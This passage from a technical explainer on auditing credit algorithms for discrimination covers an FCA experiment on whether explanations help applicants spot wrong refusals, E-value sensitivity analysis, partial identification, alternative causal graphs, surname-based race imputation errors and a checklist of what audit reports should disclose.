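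*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that someone who challenges a LIME or Shapley explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself. This is a fair objection to LIME, but not to Nair and colleagues' method, which runs the lender's own program on every altered file. *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a post on the blog SmarterArticles, reports that the legal scholar Łukasz Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". It also quotes the EU Court of Justice's press release on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, according to which an explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge" the decision. If Freiesleben and colleagues are right, telling someone how different data would have changed the result may help them understand a refusal without giving them enough to overturn it. They argue that the GDPR already entitles people to the better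 kinds of evidence, though no court has ruled this in the cases they cite.

Huang and Grote's paper limits the scope of Freiesleben and colleagues' argument, though it isn't a reply to it. If changing only an applicant's race would reverse a refusal, that counterfactual is good grounds for a challenge whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such ethical objections aside. Huang and Grote also require only enough evidence to trigger a review, not to settle it. The two papers largely agree about errors of prediction. In Huang and Grote's example, a mortgage applicant who is refused because of a wrong debt-to-income ratio would discover the mistake more reliably by checking the bank's record than by reading a counterfactual.

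### The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has tested whether explanations help ordinary people notice mistakes in credit decisions. For *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 British adults online. Each saw five invented credit applications and decided whether to accept or challenge the result, earning money for correct answers. One application was rightly approved and one rightly refused. The other three were wrongly refused: one because the data included a debt collection that never happened, one because the algorithm relied on a single input, and one because the algorithm ignored relevant inputs, including an income of £280,000.

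The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of explanation. The control group saw all the data available to the algorithm, along with each item's source and its average among past applicants. A second group saw only the inputs the algorithm had used, with their importance and direction. This is the closest of the four to an American refusal notice. A third group also saw averages and sources for those inputs, and a fourth saw the exact decision rule as well. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives the example of a rule that accepts applicants with no recent debt collections and no recent late payments.

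| Explanation | Spotted the false data | Spotted reliance on one input | Spotted the ignored inputs | All five judged correctly, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data (control) | 92% | 77% | 51% | 82% |
| Inputs used | 94% | 71% | 40% | 79% |
| Inputs used, averages and sources | 95% | 71% | 36% | 78% |
| The same, plus the decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 75% |

Explaining how the algorithm worked helped people slightly with false data, though not significantly when the explanation included the rule. It also made them worse at noticing bad reasoning. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the logic checked whether the algorithm had followed it instead of asking whether it made sense. A simpler possible reason is that the control group's explanation set the applicant's £280,000 beside the average income of about £43,000, while the other explanations left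 out the inputs that the algorithm had ignored. But adding the rule cut the share who noticed the reliance on one input from 71% to 59%, and the missing inputs can't account for that drop because the last two groups otherwise saw the same information.

Three of the four refusals in the experiment were wrong, so someone who challenged every refusal would have judged 80% of the cases correctly. Participants did not do this, since at least 93% of every group accepted the correct refusal. But the researchers labelled decisions right or wrong using their own simplified model of late payment. They also had no group without an explanation, so the results rank the four explanations but do not show whether any of them is better than no explanation.

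People's confidence was a poor guide to their performance. In the control group, 72% felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision and 62% thought they had enough information. The other three groups made more mistakes, yet 76% to 78% felt confident and 74% to 78% thought they had enough information.

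## Testing how much the answer depends on the assumptions

An auditor can be confident about an estimate whose assumptions are false. The usual 95% confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which applicants are in the data. It doesn't account for a hidden cause, an arrow missing from the causal diagram or a wrong guess about someone's race, so the auditor has to check for each of these separately.

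### Hidden causes and the E-value

A hidden cause of both group membership and denial can create an apparent effect where none exists, and the loan data won't reveal it. The auditor can still calculate how strong such a cause would have to be. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, start from the risk ratio RR, which here is group 1's denial rate divided by group 0's after adjusting for everything recorded. Suppose that a hidden factor is r times as common in group 1, and that it multiplies the chance of denial by d among applicants of the same group. It can then inflate the risk ratio by a factor of at most

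r × d / (r + d − 1)

If r and d are equal, each must reach the following value to explain away the whole effect:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured confounder would need to have with both the applicant attribute and the model's output to fully explain the observed association, beyond the measured covariates. If one of these two risk ratios is smaller than the E-value, the other must be larger. An observed risk ratio of 2 has an E-value of 3.41, and an observed risk ratio of 1.1 has an E-value of 1.43.

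*Decomposing Discrimination* estimated that race directly added 1.9 percentage points to Black applicants' denial rate in New York. To apply the formula to a difference in rates, the auditor divides one adjusted rate by the other, as *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains. White applicants had a denial rate of 9.5%, so

RR = (9.5 + 1.9) / 9.5 = 1.2

E-value = 1.2 + √(1.2 × 0.2) = 1.69

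The paper reports 1.68 because it uses the unrounded effect of 1.86 points. A shortage of cash reserves could explain the effect if it were 1.5 times as common among Black applicants as among similar white applicants and doubled the chance of denial, because 1.5 × 2 / 2.5 = 1.2. This is plausible, since Bhutta and colleagues found signs that Black applicants did worse on factors missing from mortgage data, which include cash reserves.

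The auditor should also apply the formula to the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, as *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) recommends. If the interval includes no effect, the E-value is 1. The lower end of the New York interval is 0.1 points, which gives

RR = 9.6 / 9.5 = 1.01

E-value = 1.11

A hidden factor that was 12% more common among Black applicants and raised denials by 12% could therefore make the estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Decomposing Discrimination* plots a curve for the lower end but doesn't state this number. It treats an E-value well above 2 as a sign of robustness, and neither figure meets that standard. The data are compatible with direct discrimination, but also with a small difference between the groups in an unrecorded factor.

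That E-value concerns a hidden cause of race and denial. The more serious worry about the New York study was a hidden cause of applicants' finances and denial, such as savings. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2016) shows that the same formula covers this case, except that r now compares the groups among people with the same finances. As in the earlier savings example, r can differ from 1 even if the two groups have equal savings overall. For comparison, the paper's E-values for a genetic variant's effect on lung cancer other than through smoking are 2.83 for the estimate and 2.02 for the lower end of its interval.

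Critics say the E-value only restates the risk ratio. Ding partly accepts this in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), but defends the number because it has a meaning of its own. Auditors can mainly use it to name a possible unmeasured confounder and ask whether that confounder could be as strong as the E-value requires.

The test also can't settle whether a factor above the threshold explains the effect away. It can only rule out factors below the threshold, as Porotsky (2026) points out in *Inverse Confounding Analysis*. If the auditor can also say how common the factor is, Porotsky's method lists every joint distribution that fits and calculates what share of them would remove the effect. That share isn't a probability, because there is no reason to think the distributions are equally likely.

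### Hidden influences on individual counterfactuals

A model that passes a test of counterfactual fairness may fail it if two of the unobserved terms have a common cause. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measure how badly it could fail. In terms of the invented lender, they would start with a model that scores applicants only on u1 and u2, which they estimate on the assumption that the two are unrelated. They would then proceed as follows:

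1. Assume that u1 and u2 have a correlation of, say, 0.3, and refit the equations for income and debt.
2. Use the new equations to calculate what each applicant's income and debt would have been in the other group.
3. Run those figures through the original model and average the squared changes in its output.
4. Repeat with larger correlations until the average change becomes unacceptable, and ask experts whether a correlation of that size is plausible.

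They tried this on American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an admission test, with race as the protected attribute. Unfairness rose quickly at small correlations, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. They suspect that slightly wrong equations caused the first rise and numerical problems caused the second. Unfairness always stayed below their figure for ordinary models with or without race as an input. However, the two aren't directly comparable, because that figure measures how far an ordinary model's predictions are from the fair model's, not how much they change with race.

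The method can also be falsely reassuring. If all the equations are linear and group membership may affect every characteristic directly, the assumed correlation makes no difference, because the gaps between the groups' averages already determine how much each person's income and debt would change. But a hidden factor that affected both group membership and the other characteristics would distort those gaps, and the method assumes there is none.

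### Reporting a range

When an auditor can't defend the assumptions needed for a single answer, they can instead report every value that the data and the remaining assumptions allow. This is called partial identification. Dropping monotonicity in the payment-history example produced such a range. More data won't shrink the range to a point. If the range is wide, the single answer came mostly from the dropped assumptions.

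Rho and colleagues compute ranges for an effect when every variable in the data has a few categories. The auditor supplies a causal graph, which may include hidden common causes. The method gives each hidden cause enough states to reproduce any pattern in the data. A hidden cause linked to four yes-or-no variables needs 17 states. The method then repeatedly draws distributions for the hidden causes and equations that match the data, and calculates the effect under each draw. Rho and colleagues discarded the first 2,000 draws, kept the next 4,000 and reported the middle 95% of the calculated effects.

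Their real data came from COMPAS, a program used in American courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They estimated effects on the chance of a high-risk score, in percentage points:

| Attribute and effect | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Race, spurious | 23.5 to 27.7 | 4.2 |
| Age, direct | −23.5 to 0.1 | 23.6 |
| Age, spurious | −26.1 to 31.6 | 57.7 |
| Sex, indirect | −5.8 to 17.4 | 23.2 |

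The paper's text gives the width for age's spurious effect as 41.7 points, which doesn't match its table. With either width, the last three intervals include zero, so they don't establish even whether the effect is positive or negative.

The interval for race is narrow because Rho and colleagues drew no causal path from race to the score in their graph, which makes the direct and indirect effects zero by assumption. The spurious part must then equal the raw gap of 25.4 points, which can be calculated directly from the data, so the interval's width reflects only sampling error. An auditor who thought that race affected people's criminal records, through policing for example, would add that arrow to the graph and could get a much wider interval.

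The middle 95% of draws also leaves out some models that fit the data, and how many depends on how the computer draws them. An auditor who wants something closer to a worst case should also report the smallest and largest values.

### Repeating the audit with other graphs

A range calculated from one graph can be wrong if the graph is wrong, so the auditor adds and removes arrows to see whether the answer changes.

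The arrows from group to income, from group to debt ratio, and from income to debt ratio may each be present or absent, so eight graphs are consistent with the invented lender's program and the order of events. An auditor could fit all eight to a large set of the lender's files and use each one to calculate what the refused applicant would have scored in group 0.

| Other arrows in the graph | With an arrow from group to income | Without it |
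|---|---|---|
| None | 530 | 510 |
| Income to debt ratio | 534 | 510 |
| Group to debt ratio | 534 | 514 |
| Both | 534 | 510 |

With a cutoff of 520, the applicant gets the loan in four graphs and not in the other four. This even split doesn't mean that each outcome has a 50% chance. The arrow from group to income determines the outcome in all eight graphs, while the other two arrows change the score by only 4 points, so the auditor mainly needs evidence about the first arrow. The data in this example provide that evidence, since average incomes differ by 10 thousand between the groups and nothing else could explain the gap.

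Valério and colleagues automate the process for larger graphs. For each resampled version of the data, they list every graph that the discovery algorithm can't rule out, and they calculate the share of a classifier's decisions that would switch under each graph if the attribute changed. They report the range of these switch rates but not how many graphs would reverse an auditor's verdict. In their simulation without constraints, the classifier would have passed an audit under at least some of the graphs and failed under others.

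On the COMPAS data, requiring race, age and sex to come before all other variables left 352 causal graphs. Changing white defendants to Black then reversed 24.5% to 29.1% of a logistic regression's predictions that a person would not reoffend, depending on the graph. For a random forest, the range was 41.7% to 42.3%. On American census data, the result depended on the constraints. Without any, the audit suggested no discrimination by sex, but with high uncertainty. When sex had to come before jobs and education, the audit showed discrimination against women with high confidence. This last experiment used only ten resamples, and its reported count of 16 graphs from 29 equivalence classes can't be right, because every class contains at least one graph.

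### Guessing applicants' race

Auditors of American lenders often have to guess applicants' race. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a surname with an address. Suppose that 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group 1, and that the applicant's neighbourhood contains four times as large a share of all group 1 members as of all group 0 members. The probability that the applicant belongs to group 1 is then

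(0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1) = 63%

The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption fails when relatives live near each other. Regulators have relied on the method in major cases. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) mentions one involving a $98 million fine against a car lender.

Many auditors assign an applicant to a group if the probability that the applicant belongs to it is above a cutoff, which puts some applicants in the wrong group. Suppose a lender approves 640 of 800 applicants in group 0 and 120 of 200 in group 1. An auditor assigns 80 members of group 0 and 60 members of group 1 to the wrong group, so the assignments are right for 86% of applicants.

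| | True groups | Errors unrelated to approval | Errors related to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, group 0 | 80.0% | 78.5% | 84.9% |
| Approval rate, group 1 | 60.0% | 67.3% | 44.5% |
| Gap | 20.0 points | 11.2 points | 40.3 points |

In the middle column, the lender approves misplaced people at the same rate as the rest of their true group. The gap shrinks by nearly half because each guessed group mixes members of both true groups. In the last column, the 60 misplaced members of group 1 live in richer areas, and the lender approves 54 of them. The 80 misplaced members of group 0 live in poorer areas, and the lender approves 32. The gap doubles, even though the guess is as accurate as in the middle column.

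In an extreme case described by Chen and colleagues, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, where 70% of people belong to the advantaged group, and nobody in a poor one, where 30% do. The true gap in approval rates between the groups is 40 points, but an auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group will report 100.

Research on real data has found that guessing people's race can make gaps between groups look smaller or larger than they are. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared guessed race with the race that North Carolina voters had reported, using car insurance premiums for their postcodes. Wrong guesses mixed the groups, which pulled the estimates towards the majority group, but errors related to local incomes and racial composition could enlarge a gap instead. *STRATA* (2025) cites a study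 by Greenwald and colleagues in which BISG understated gaps in small-business loan approvals by as much as 43%.

One warning sign is a gap that changes when the auditor moves the cutoff for assigning people to groups, as it did in Chen and colleagues' mortgage data. They propose weighting people by probability instead, so that someone with a 63% probability of being in group 1 counts as 0.63 of a member. This gives the correct gap of 40 points in their extreme case, because the lender treats neighbours alike. But weighting understates the gap if a lender approves members of group 1 less often than members of group 0 with the same surname and neighbourhood. It is therefore least reliable for finding the unequal treatment that ECOA still clearly forbids.

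*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that surnames and addresses usually leave a wide range of possible gaps between groups' approval rates. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the neighbourhoods have the same 70:30 mixtures, and the lender approves 73 of 100 people in the rich one and 27 of 100 in the poor one. If the auditor knows nothing else, the advantaged group's approval rate could be anything from 14 points lower to 94 points higher than the other group's. It is actually 10 points higher in the example, but assigning everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group gives an estimate of 46 points.

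*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) produces a single estimate by assuming that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, address and other recorded characteristics. This assumption fails if a loan officer reacts to names, and it can also fail because of marriage. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) finds that the method is less accurate for women, and that the extra errors for Asian and Hispanic women are concentrated among those who share a surname with a partner of another race. These women differ politically from others of their own race. If their household finances also differ, a lender's audit would be biased.

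Checking the guesses against applicants' real answers is better. The FDIC, an American bank regulator, lists self-tests among the exceptions to the ban on asking about race, so a lender may be able to ask a sample of applicants. The auditor should measure errors separately for approved and refused applicants, because overall accuracy wouldn't distinguish the last two columns of the table.

### Results that rest on a few applicants

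An estimate based on thousands of applicants can depend heavily on a few of them. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 applicants in group 1 have low debts, compared with half of group 0. To estimate how often the lender would deny group 1 if it had group 0's debts, the auditor gives each of those 10 applicants a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50 and each of the other 990 a weight of 0.5/0.99, or about 0.5. If the lender had decided differently about one of the 10, the estimated denial rate would change by 5 percentage points.

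The auditor can see this problem by computing the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000² / 25,253, or about 40, so the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 40 equally weighted applicants. *Decomposing Discrimination* reports neither its largest weights nor an effective sample size.

Input-only tests can have a similar problem when they rely on unrealistic files. The auditor can check for this by counting how many real files lie close to each altered one, then reporting the results separately for realistic and unrealistic files. Suppose that changing age reverses 300 of 1,000 decisions, but only 60 of those reversals occur among the 600 altered files that resemble real ones. The reversal rate is then 10% for the realistic files and 60% for the other 400. The overall rate of 30% is correct for the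 1,000 altered files, but would greatly overstate how much age matters for the lender's actual customers.

### Tests with known effects

An auditor can test the method itself by applying it to invented applicants whose true effects are known. Using the invented lender, for example, the auditor could generate 10,000 files, hide u1 and u2, and check whether the method recovers a direct effect of 5 points and an indirect effect of 24. Repeating this with hundreds of new datasets shows whether about 95% of the 95% intervals contain the true effect. Running the test with a deliberately poor model of the lender's decisions would have exposed the sign errors in the New York paper's printed formula.

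A method can pass such a test and still fail on real data, because the person who writes the simulation usually builds in the assumptions that the method needs. The New York formula, for example, would recover the right answer only if the simulated data had no hidden savings. Auditors should therefore also simulate the violations of the assumptions that worry them most and report how large the error becomes. They should also report the width of the intervals, because a very wide interval can contain the true effect without being informative. Rho and colleagues' intervals contained the true effects in a simulation of 50,000 people, but an interval from −100 to 100 points would have contained them too.

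The auditor can run a more demanding test on real files. They can change a copy of the lender's program to subtract a further 5 points from members of group 1, then check that the estimated direct effect rises by 5. Bhutta and colleagues also relied on a known effect when they checked for missing variables, because they knew that race had no direct effect on the underwriting programs.

### What a report must disclose

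An outsider can't judge a causal audit from its headline number. The report should include at least the following:

1. The exact effect, including the two attribute values compared, whether the outcome is a score or a decision, and which applicants the average covers.
2. The version of the program, the dates of the applications, and the number of files the auditor excluded and why.
3. The causal graph, with a reason for each missing arrow and a list of unmeasured causes.
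4. The source of the protected attribute. If the auditor guessed it, the report should give error rates by group and by loan decision, and results for several cutoffs.
5. The method used to fill in any other missing variable, especially one inferred from the lender's decision.
6. The estimate, its confidence interval, the approval or denial rate it starts from, and the code that produced it.
7. The E-values for the estimate and for the end of the interval nearest to no effect, with at least one named hidden cause and evidence of its likely strength.
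8. The range of answers under weaker assumptions, the number of graphs tried, how many reversed the verdict, and which arrows were responsible.
9. The largest weights, the effective sample size, and the share of altered files that resemble no real applicant's.
10. The results of tests with known effects, including the ones that the method failed.
11. Every analysis the auditor ran, which of them the auditor had planned before seeing the results, and who paid for the work.
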